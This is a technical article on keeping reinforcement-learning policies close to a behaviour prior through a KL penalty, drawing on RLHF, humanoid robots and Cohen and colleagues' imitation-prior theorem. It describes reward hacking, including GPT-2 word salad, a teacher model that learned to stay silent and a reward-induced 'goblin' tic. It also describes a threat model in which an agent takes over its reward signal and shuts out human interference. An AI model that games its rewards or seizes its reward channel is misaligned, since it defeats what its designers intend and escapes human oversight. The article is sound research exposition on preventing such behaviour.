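# Regularising learned policies toward a behaviour prior: keeping behaviour natural without losing capability

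## What a behaviour prior is and why optimised policies leave natural behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers use reinforcement learning to make robots walk, to play games and to turn raw language models into assistants. But a policy trained hard on a reward often settles into behaviour that no person would show and that a robot should not attempt. A common remedy is to keep the policy near a behaviour prior, a probability distribution that describes ordinary, acceptable behaviour, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy departs from the prior. Researchers also call the prior the base, anchor, default or reference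 policy, and call using such a penalty regularisation.

A language model experiment makes the problem easy to see. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, short excerpts from books and rewarded it for continuing them in a positive tone. The reward came from a classifier, a second network trained on Amazon product reviews to tell favourable text from unfavourable. One excerpt broke off as a woman thought about a man who had given her so much. Before the reward training, GPT-2 continued it with "had no idea how to release that gift, but she knew". After training on the classifier's score alone, it produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and it produced the same string when sampled again.

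The classifier's score was a proxy reward, the number that training maximises. The true reward was what the designers wanted, which was cheerful prose that followed from the excerpt. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. Drift is the movement of a policy away from its prior during training. Drift is not a fault in itself, since a policy that never moved would have learned nothing. But GPT-2 had already learned how people write from a large body of text, so its original version could serve as the behaviour prior. With a penalty for drifting from this prior and a reward based on human judgements, Ziegler and colleagues got readable continuations that raters preferred to the original model's in 88% of comparisons.

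In the experiments of *RuN* (2025) on a walking humanoid robot, a standard method that learned from scratch, with no model of human motion, followed the commanded speed slightly more accurately than the paper's own method but moved extremely unnaturally. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a simulated body. Its policy was kept close to motion-capture recordings with the help of a discriminator and an extra critic. Human raters mostly found this policy more human-like than one that a standard algorithm had trained on the task reward alone.

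The humanoid and the text model went wrong for different reasons. The humanoid's reward was incomplete. It measured speed, and the robot kept to the required speed, but a body can move at a given speed in many ways, few of which look human, and the reward did not favour those few. The text model's reward was also inaccurate. The classifier was trained on reviews that people wrote, so its scores for word salad meant very little. Training searches for the text that scores highest, which includes text the classifier overrates, and a harder search finds more of it. Even rare disagreement between the reward and what the designers want can therefore do great damage. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts its analysis from this point.

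Drift can also be slight enough to escape notice for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. One source was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality setting, and OpenAI found many creature words in the text it used for the supervised training of a later model, GPT-5.5. If a model trained on such text becomes the next reference, it will have the same habit, and a penalty for departing from the reference will not remove it.

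### The basic objective and its solution

To penalise departures one needs a measure of them, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a prior π₀ over actions a, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

The KL divergence is the average, over actions drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the policy and its probability under the prior. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always takes the same action has a divergence of 0.36 nats if the prior gives that action a probability of 70%, and 4.6 nats if the prior gives it 1%.

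The divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the policy comes first, the penalty is large where the policy puts substantial probability on something the prior makes unlikely. The penalty for dropping some of the prior's behaviours is comparatively small. Other measures include the chi-squared divergence, and one can compare occupancy measures (how often a policy visits each state) instead of single choices.

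The basic objective is the expected reward minus the divergence, weighted by a regularisation strength λ:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Ziegler et al. and Lambert write β instead of λ, while *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar et al., 2019) uses α.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which Lambert derives at length and which takes only a few steps. Write both terms as one sum over the policy's actions:

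J(π) = −λ Σ π(a) { ln[π(a) / π₀(a)] − r(a)/λ }

Since r(a)/λ is the logarithm of exp(r(a)/λ), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −λ Σ π(a) ln{ π(a) / [π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ)] }

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

The objective then becomes

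J(π) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimal policy, and it gives each action a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(reward/λ).

The formula applies separately to each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. In a task with many steps, the exponent uses a forecast of all later reward minus all later penalties instead of the immediate reward. In practice, training only approaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for the sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the prior and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their policies still fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

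To illustrate the formula, suppose a simulated robot can cross a room in three ways. It can walk (prior probability 0.70, proxy reward 1), jog (0.29, reward 2), or exploit a simulator fault that throws it across (0.01, reward 6). At λ = 1 the weights are 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, 0.29 × e² = 2.14 and 0.01 × e⁶ = 4.03. They sum to 8.08, so the exploit has probability 4.03/8.08, or about 50%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ. Its last column assumes that the true value of walking and jogging equals their proxy reward and that the exploit is worth nothing.

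| λ | Walk | Jog | Exploit | KL from prior (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 54% | 37% | 9% | 0.16 | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 50% | 1.67 | 3.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1% | 99% | 4.48 | 5.95 | 0.02 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table while the true reward collapses, so anyone watching only the proxy would see no problem. The change is also abrupt, because the odds of the exploit against walking are its prior odds, 1 to 70, times exp(5/λ), which grows rapidly as λ falls. At λ = 2 the exploit is still rare, near λ = 1.18 the three actions are about equally likely, and at λ = 0.5 the policy almost always chooses the exploit. Only the ratio of reward to λ enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

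The penalty's effect depends largely on the prior. Galashov and colleagues note that a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability, turns the penalty into a bonus for variety, known as an entropy bonus. In the example, a uniform prior at λ = 2 would leave the exploit with a probability of 82% instead of 9%. Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus without the language prior, and the text was still gibberish, though slightly more varied. However, no finite λ reduces an action's probability to zero unless the prior already gives it zero probability, in which case it stays at zero whatever its reward.

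### Three aims for one penalty

Designers add this penalty for at least three purposes, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different priors.

One purpose of a behaviour prior is to keep behaviour natural or safe for its own sake. The prior then supplies a part of the task that the reward leaves out. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, asked raters to judge style and relied on a penalty for departing from the prior to keep the text coherent and on topic. Natural behaviour is not always good behaviour, however. In one of the team's training runs, a bug reversed the reward but left the penalty unchanged. Because raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write it from any opening, however innocent. A reversed reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the prior kept this text fluent.

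A second purpose of regularisation is to protect against a faulty reward. A learned reward is reliable only near its training data, and Ziegler and colleagues wanted their penalty to keep the policy near that data. The prior need not be natural or even very competent for this purpose. Cohen and colleagues require only that designers can trust it to avoid the particular bad outcomes they fear.

A cap on KL divergence may give little protection when an agent acts repeatedly. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and capped the KL divergence over each whole conversation. Under a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student scored as neutral, half the maximum. Most of the divergence came at the start. Once the conversation had gone quiet, the prior made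 further silence likely, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The three-action example doesn't show this effect because its agent chooses only once.

The third purpose is to keep abilities the model already had, which was the main aim of *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016). The researchers wanted a network that had learned melodies from real songs to obey some rules of music theory without losing the rest of what it knew. When they trained it on the rules alone, the notes it chose had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions at each step would give. The versions with a prior stayed closer to the song data throughout three million training steps.

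The three purposes are easy to confuse in language models because one network, the model before reward training, commonly serves all of them. They are easier to tell apart in robotics. Motion capture of people can make a robot's gait natural, but it contains no information about how that robot had learned to open a door. The robot's own previous policy would preserve its ability to open the door, but also any unnatural gait.

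Two related techniques use similar penalties for other reasons. Liang, Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Moment Matching Q-Learning* that when an agent trains from a fixed dataset, with no new trials, its value estimates are unreliable for actions outside the data. The penalty keeps the policy close to actions for which the estimates have some support. Trust-region methods limit how far a policy moves from its own recent version in one update, which controls the pace of learning. Galashov and colleagues point out that in principle these methods should not change the optimum, whereas a behaviour prior is meant to.

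### From melodies to language models

KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy, is older than its use on neural networks. Jaques and colleagues credit it to work by Todorov in 2007 and by Kappen, Rawlik and their colleagues in 2012. In a 2017 paper, Jaques and colleagues introduced a prior that a deep network had learned from data. They trained the network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and trained a second copy on music rules. In the original network's output, 63% of notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. After the second stage of training, almost none did, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

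Their second experiment, on character strings that encode drug-like molecules, went less smoothly. The model could exploit the reward by repeating "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so the team added penalties by hand to block both. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the molecules became simpler and a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The prior did little to discourage carbon-heavy strings because carbon was also highly likely under it.

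In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, using rewards learned from human comparisons. This combination, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was later used in InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. That is no longer true. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert still calls KL distance from a reference the most popular regulariser for training on human feedback, but reports that many models trained to reason through problems have dropped it, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1. Their training runs are longer, which makes exploration more valuable, and their rewards are less prone to over-optimisation. This fits the second purpose well, since a reward that is harder to exploit calls for less protection. It leaves open how removing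 the penalty affects naturalness and earlier abilities.

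## Learning a prior from recorded behaviour, and where it cannot be trusted

Most behaviour priors come from recordings of people, or of other trusted agents, doing ordinary things. Engineers train a network to give those recordings high probability.

Text is the simplest case. Each point in a document shows the text so far and the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next, so a network can learn by predicting that token. The probability it gives a whole reply is the product of the probabilities it gives the tokens. Game records have the same form, since a chess record shows each position and the move the player chose. Researchers call this kind of training behavioural cloning. Where actions are continuous, as with the joints of a robot hand, the network usually outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and training adjusts both to make the recorded actions as probable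 as possible.

Motion capture records the positions of a body over time but not the forces that moved it, so it contains no actions to clone. Tirinzoni and colleagues compared states instead. They trained a discriminator to distinguish the states the policy visited from those in the recordings, and used its output as a score for human likeness.

The recordings came from AMASS, a large public collection of motion capture. The team removed motions that involved objects, such as stepping onto boxes, and estimated velocities from successive positions. It kept 8,902 motions (about 29 hours) for training and held back 990 (about 3 hours) for testing. Some recordings still had flickering joints or limbs that passed through the body, which a simulated humanoid cannot reproduce exactly. Motions for a real robot must also be adapted to its proportions, which differ from a human's. In *BFM-Zero*, Li,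 Luo and colleagues (2025) converted human motions into joint angles for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints.

### Checking what the recordings cover

The usual check is to test the policy on recordings held back from training. Tirinzoni and colleagues' policy could follow 83% of the motions in both the training and test sets, so it had not merely memorised its examples. But both sets came from the same collection, so movements rare in one were likely to be rare in the other. The policy struggled with tasks far from the recordings, particularly movements on the ground, and it sometimes looked unnatural when falling or standing.

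*BFM-Zero* used a different collection, LAFAN1, which includes clips of people falling and getting up. When the researchers pulled the robot to the floor, it got up in a way they describe as natural. The two systems differ in more than their data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Li and colleagues also trained versions of one system on LAFAN1 alone (2.4 hours), on two parts of AMASS alone (6.5 hours) and on mixtures of the two. They then gave each version a set of rewards for tasks such as walking at a given speed, crouching or raising the arms. Performance on these rewards dropped when training used only the AMASS motions, although they were nearly three times as long as LAFAN1. Li and colleagues think LAFAN1 was closer to most of the tasks. The test may also have favoured LAFAN1, because the system chose its behaviour for each reward by scoring 600,000 states taken from that collection.

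In a second test, the models had to follow AMASS motions that were in neither of the two training parts. Models trained on LAFAN1 alone soon stopped improving as the networks grew, probably because the test motions were more like the AMASS training data. This result comes from a single training run per model. Still, the better collection depended on the task, and the number of hours did not reliably predict which one it would be.

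A policy may also ignore part of its data. To check for this, Li and colleagues cut LAFAN1 into 862 clips of about ten seconds, had the policy perform 1,000 randomly chosen behaviours, and matched each performance to the nearest clip. Only 26% of the clips were the nearest match to any performance. The team then counted a clip as covered if it was at most a certain margin further from a performance than the nearest clip was, and at a margin of 0.7 every clip counted. (The distance is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one set of poses must shift to match another.)

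That is a lenient standard. The random behaviours were typically about 1.5 away from the nearest clip, whereas the policy came within about 0.6 of a clip when asked to follow it. The test is therefore better evidence that the random behaviours were varied than that they reproduced the recordings. It also does not cover situations the recordings lack. The error on poses from outside the training collection is more useful for those. It was about a third higher on ten poses from AMASS than on 21 poses from LAFAN1, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

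### Confident and wrong away from the data

Gaps in the data would do less harm if the prior became less certain there, but neural networks often become more certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, cloned demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door and mapped the variance of the resulting prior. The variance was small along the demonstrated paths, as it should be, but fell almost to zero away from them. Training fits the network to the recorded states and does not constrain its variance elsewhere.

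The KL penalty turns this false confidence into a strong force. For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the divergence in one dimension is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

The KL divergence between the policy and the prior has the prior's variance, σ₀², in its denominator. Suppose the policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the prior's. The divergence is 1.6 nats if the prior's variance is 0.25, 12.5 nats if it is 0.01, and 128 nats if it is 0.001. The gradient that pulls the policy towards the prior also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². The pull is therefore strongest in states missing from the recorded data, where the prior's variance is smallest and its mean is little more than a guess.

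Rudner and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first took a prior whose mean actions reached 60% of the best possible performance and gave it a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded and the returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

The second experiment isolated the effect of the prior's variance by giving every prior the same mean. Following that mean alone opened the door about 80% of the time. Policies trained with variances from neural networks did far worse, never succeeding more than 20% of the time and eventually getting worse. The policy trained with variances from a Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

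A Gaussian process predicts directly from the recorded examples, using a formula for how similar two states are. Its variance in a new state is a fixed starting value minus the part that similar recorded states account for. Almost nothing is subtracted far from the recordings, so the variance is close to its starting value and the penalty is weak. The policy therefore stays close to the demonstrator near recorded states and explores elsewhere.

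Simpler repairs did not work. The neural priors in these experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. Such a floor stops the penalty from becoming infinite, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards a bad mean. Ensembles, which combine several networks and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty, did not fully prevent the collapse either.

With the Gaussian process prior, the hand reached a stable 90% success rate on the door task within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of what the strongest competing method needed. On a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen. Training takes longer as the amount of data grows. The time for one round on the running task rose from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 recorded steps, and to 47 with 15,000. The prior is therefore practical for a few dozen demonstrations, but not for the amount of text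 used to train a language model.

Rudner and colleagues wanted faster learning from a reward they trusted, so a prior that leaves the policy free in unfamiliar states suited their purpose. That freedom becomes a weakness if the reward is faulty.

### When the prior is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues examine that weakness. Designers want to keep a new policy close to a trusted one, such as the conduct of careful people, but they have only a model that imitates the trusted policy. Training the model makes the KL divergence from the trusted policy to the model small, and the penalty makes the divergence from the new policy to the model small. Small values for both do not guarantee that the new policy is close to the trusted one.

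With ordinary distances that would follow, because two towns that are each a mile from a third cannot be more than two miles apart. KL divergence does not obey this rule, called the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, and the imitation presses it 1% of the time. The divergence from the operator to the imitation is only 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the operator, because the new policy sometimes presses the button and the operator never does.

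Theorem 1 in the paper shows why, for an ideal learner, more data need not reduce the stray 1% to zero.

In the theorem's setting, trusted people choose an agent's first actions, and a Bayesian imitator learns from them. The imitator considers every computer program that could generate behaviour and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler programs start with more weight. Programs that predict the people's actions well gain weight, and the imitator's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. A reward-maximising agent then takes over, with the imitator as its prior.

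Any program that has predicted the people well has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event occurs, then searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it. The variant needs extra code only to recognise the event, compute the reward, set the target and run the search. If this code adds Δ bits, the variant's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

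Until the event occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights. Every program in the collection has such a variant, so when the event occurs, programs with at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight predict the reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log of the reward-seeking policy's probability divided by the imitator's is thus at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, and so is the KL divergence. This limit holds for the rest of the agent's life, however long, because the switch adds to the divergence only once.

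The agent can also save its allowance by imitating people until a simple, unprecedented event occurs. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, and these run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, time step one trillion is unprecedented when it arrives but very easy to describe.

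This matters only if the highest reward is not also the best outcome, as the paper assumes. For an agent in the real world, the only way to secure near-maximal reward permanently might be to take control of the reward signal and keep people from interfering. Under the theorem, a cap on divergence may not rule out that policy, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way.

### The experiment with a silent teacher

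The paper's experiment, in which the teacher was rewarded for a student's cheerful replies, used Mistral's openly available language model Mixtral-8x7B. The untuned model served as both the teacher's prior and the student.

The researchers first tried the standard method, a fixed penalty on every token, but could not find a setting that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. A penalty large enough to stop such a strategy kept the agent from learning anything. The three-action robot in the previous section changed just as abruptly when λ fell.

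They therefore gave the agent a budget for how far it could diverge from Mixtral in each conversation. At every token, one output of the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the agent's distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that produced that much divergence. The budget rose from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training. The team made three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent collected much less reward than the others.

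With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher settled into the silence described earlier. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies, and so more reward, within the 256-token limit. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent. The teacher still used almost all of that budget to move towards silence, and partly succeeded.

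GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred on each question and how often. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untuned Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against untuned Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
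| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to settle on a pattern only if the prior gives that pattern a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the imitation but more than 10 nats from the people being imitated, which is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. They did not measure how often such conversations occur in the data.

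The team also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens without raising the budget, which halved the divergence available per token. The share of empty replies still stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a long conversation is normal, and the team advises people who train language models to monitor the total divergence.

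### How much the argument establishes

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the agent moves to a policy that is simple because a short program can describe it as "whatever earns the most reward", whereas the teacher's silence is simple because an empty reply is a very easy pattern to continue. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They did observe that a predictive model assigns some probability to simple behaviour its demonstrators would hardly ever show, and that a reward-seeking agent can find that behaviour and amplify it. The evidence comes from one base model, one reward and six usable runs.

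The size of Δ also matters. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary program text. Any real search procedure is much longer, so the theorem does not show that a budget of 20 nats would permit a reward-maximising policy. The theorem matters more for agents that run for a long time. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch would use at most 693 nats, and an agent whose budget grows by a hundredth of a nat per token would accumulate that much in about 70,000 tokens. A chatbot whose budget resets with each conversation is therefore safer than an agent whose unused budget accumulates over months.

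A trained network is also not a Solomonoff inductor. The paper cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but it does not assume that the theory carries over. The robot-hand experiments are a reason for caution, because their neural priors ruled out too much in unfamiliar states, whereas the theorem concerns an imitator that rules out too little. A designer may meet either error, and the two need opposite corrections.

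The argument also gives no reason to fear imitation by itself. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would be unlikely to cause human extinction. If an imitator has a 1 in 22,000 chance of some strange behaviour, sampling from it will rarely produce that behaviour, but an optimiser that uses the imitator as its prior can make the behaviour routine.

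### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which two of its authors had developed earlier with Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. To choose the set, it ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it.

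Suppose two models of a driver remain in the set. One gives braking a probability of 90%, swerving 10% and accelerating zero. The other gives 70%, 20% and 10%. The imitator takes the lower probability for each action, which gives 70%, 10% and zero, a total of 80%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks a person what to do. A weighted average of the two models would have given accelerating some probability, which an optimiser could have increased.

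If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so it gives zero probability to anything the demonstrator would never do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so capping its divergence from the imitator also caps its divergence from the demonstrator. The paper summarises the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

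To keep this guarantee, the agent must stop or wait for a person when the models disagree completely, because no action is left. Requests for help become rarer, since the sum of their cubed probability over all time is finite. But this result alone would allow the probability to fall only slightly faster than the inverse cube root of the number of steps, which could mean a request at about one step in a hundred after a million steps. The guarantee also requires α to be smaller than the true demonstrator's starting weight. That weight would be tiny for anything as complicated as a person, so the set of models might have to be very large and early requests very frequent.

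There is also no practical way to compute such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities. They still describe the remedy as a theoretical alternative in the conference version of the paper, published in July 2025.

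### Practical relatives and objections

A method from late 2025 applies a similar idea to existing models. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of several models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an answer from one model at random and looks up the probability each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values. After R rejected answers, it returns nothing.

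For example, suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give an answer the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. If one gives it 30% and the others 0.01% each, the algorithm accepts it about once in every thousand times it is drawn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models.

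This method can also fail to return an answer. How often it does depends on a sum: the s lowest probabilities for each answer are averaged, and the averages are added up over all answers. If the sum is 0.5, ten rounds fail about once in a thousand attempts. If it is 0.01, they fail 90% of the time. Small sums are a serious obstacle for language models, because even harmless ones may overlap very little in the exact long texts they are likely to write. The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time, so leaks of information can add up over repeated calls. The method filters finished outputs and does not supply a prior for reinforcement learning, although a distribution built from the lowest probabilities would be a natural candidate.

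A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reports that the protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models. Its modified algorithm tracks acceptance probabilities after failed draws and excludes models that look unsafe for the current task.

Another approach is to make the reward pessimistic and leave the prior alone. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to make it less likely to overrate bad answers. With the original reward, policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic reward, they did better without the penalty, even though they moved a long way from the prior. This supports the view that drift is harmful mainly when it leads to errors in the reward. But the result concerns protection from a faulty reward, and a high performance score does not show that behaviour stayed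 natural in ways the evaluation did not measure.

Some readers doubt that imitation is the right foundation. In a discussion of Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The counter-argument was that rewards may generalise further than behaviour, because a person can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without being able to recognise every step towards it as something a person might do. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the original objection, since they expect their method to perform somewhat above human level but have no plan for reaching the highest level.

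Another comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The commenter suggested measuring divergence at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal in summary as well as token by token. A summary of a lesson in which nobody speaks would probably look strange, but the commenter noted that someone would have to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

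## Making a prior without demonstrations

Sometimes there is nothing suitable to imitate. People don't have the body of a four-legged robot, and they seldom write out the thousands of words of reasoning that a language model may produce before answering a hard question. Designers have instead described ordinary behaviour using lists of physical faults, simplified mechanical models, the agent's own habits, earlier versions of the same network and rules written by hand.

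### Penalties for physical faults

The most direct substitute for demonstrations is a list of penalties for things the body should not do. Li and colleagues gave BFM-Zero six. At each simulated step, the training program measures each fault, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results.

| Penalty | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Joint limits | −10 | Pushing a joint to the end of its range |
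| Ankle roll | −4 | Tipping the ankles sideways |
| Feet slip | −2 | Sliding the feet along the ground |
| Self-contact | −1 | Hitting one part of the body with another |
| Feet orientation | −0.4 | Tilting the feet, which makes a poor base |
| Action rate | −0.1 | Changing the commands to the joints abruptly |

Joint limits matter because reaching one can damage the robot, and because motors respond in a highly nonlinear way near the end of a joint's range, which the simulator does not fully reproduce. Without the six penalties, the real robot became highly unstable, although removing them made little difference in simulation. The robot tended to use large commands that the simulator modelled badly, and its feet landed less precisely than they had in simulation.

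The weights do not rank the faults by importance, because the faults have different units. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for a similar list in a later humanoid system. Its smoothness penalty is 0.1 times the sum, over all 29 joints, of the squared change in each joint's command from one step to the next. Commands run from −5 to 5, so a joint command that crosses the whole range in one step adds a penalty of 10, while the same change spread evenly over ten steps adds only 1 in total. The joint-limit penalty applies in the last 2.5% of each joint's range at either end and grows in proportion to how far the joint is past that threshold. With a weight of 10, a joint that is 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) past it adds 0.5 at every step.

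The list of penalties also has to suit the robot's surroundings. Wang and colleagues' robot climbs stairs, and their list penalises hard impacts and stumbling instead of self-contact and foot orientation. The stumbling penalty applies when the horizontal force on a foot exceeds the vertical force by more than 20 newtons, which can happen when a toe catches the edge of a step.

Such a list can define a behaviour prior. Suppose that action a has a total cost c(a), and let the prior be

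π₀(a) = exp(−c(a)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The KL penalty then becomes

−λ KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ H(π) − Σ π(a) c(a) − λ ln Z

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. For a single choice the last term is constant. Subtracting the costs from the reward and adding an entropy bonus therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty towards this prior. (Over many steps, the match is exact only if Z is the same in every state.) At λ = 1, an action that costs 3 has about 5% of the prior probability of an action that costs nothing.

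The method's weakness is that the same formula gives equal prior probability to all actions without a penalty. A robot that walks backwards with its arms above its head fits the prior as well as one that walks normally, provided its feet grip and its joints stay within their limits. The designer therefore has to foresee every fault and penalise it. In BFM-Zero, the penalties mainly protect the hardware, and the human style comes from motion capture.

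Other researchers have tried to get a natural gait from a longer list of reward terms. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (Liu and Lau, 2025) describes rewards for using little energy, staying upright, placing the feet in a regular rhythm and moving the legs symmetrically. Liu and Lau credit Yu, Turk and Liu with showing in 2018 that symmetric walking can emerge from rewards and a training curriculum, without any reference motion. But the result depends heavily on which terms the designer includes and how they are weighted, and odd mannerisms can survive careful tuning. The terms can also conflict with the task, since a robot uses the least energy when it stands still.

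### A simplified body as the teacher

Liu and Lau's method replaces most of this list with a model of a simple machine. Engineers have long planned robot movements with reduced-order models, which describe a body with only a few variables. One such model treats a walker as a point mass that moves over a supporting leg. Unpowered machines can walk down a gentle slope through gravity and inertia alone. At least part of a natural gait therefore follows from mechanics, so a designer need not copy that part from a person.

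In the first stage, Liu and Lau built a two-dimensional model with a central mass, two massless springs for legs and a point for each foot. A policy controlled the torque at the two hips and earned reward only for forward speed. Because the model was small, the policy settled into a stable gait within about 500,000 steps. Liu and Lau then ran the policy for 2,000 steps and recorded five numbers at each step: the height of the centre of mass, and the horizontal and vertical position of each foot relative to it.

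In the second stage, these records replaced motion capture. The student was a simulated humanoid with 21 controlled joints, and the researchers prevented it from moving sideways or turning. A discriminator learned to tell the student's five numbers from the teacher's. The student received a bonus of −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the numbers came from the teacher. The bonus is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9. Training weighted this bonus and the reward for speed equally.

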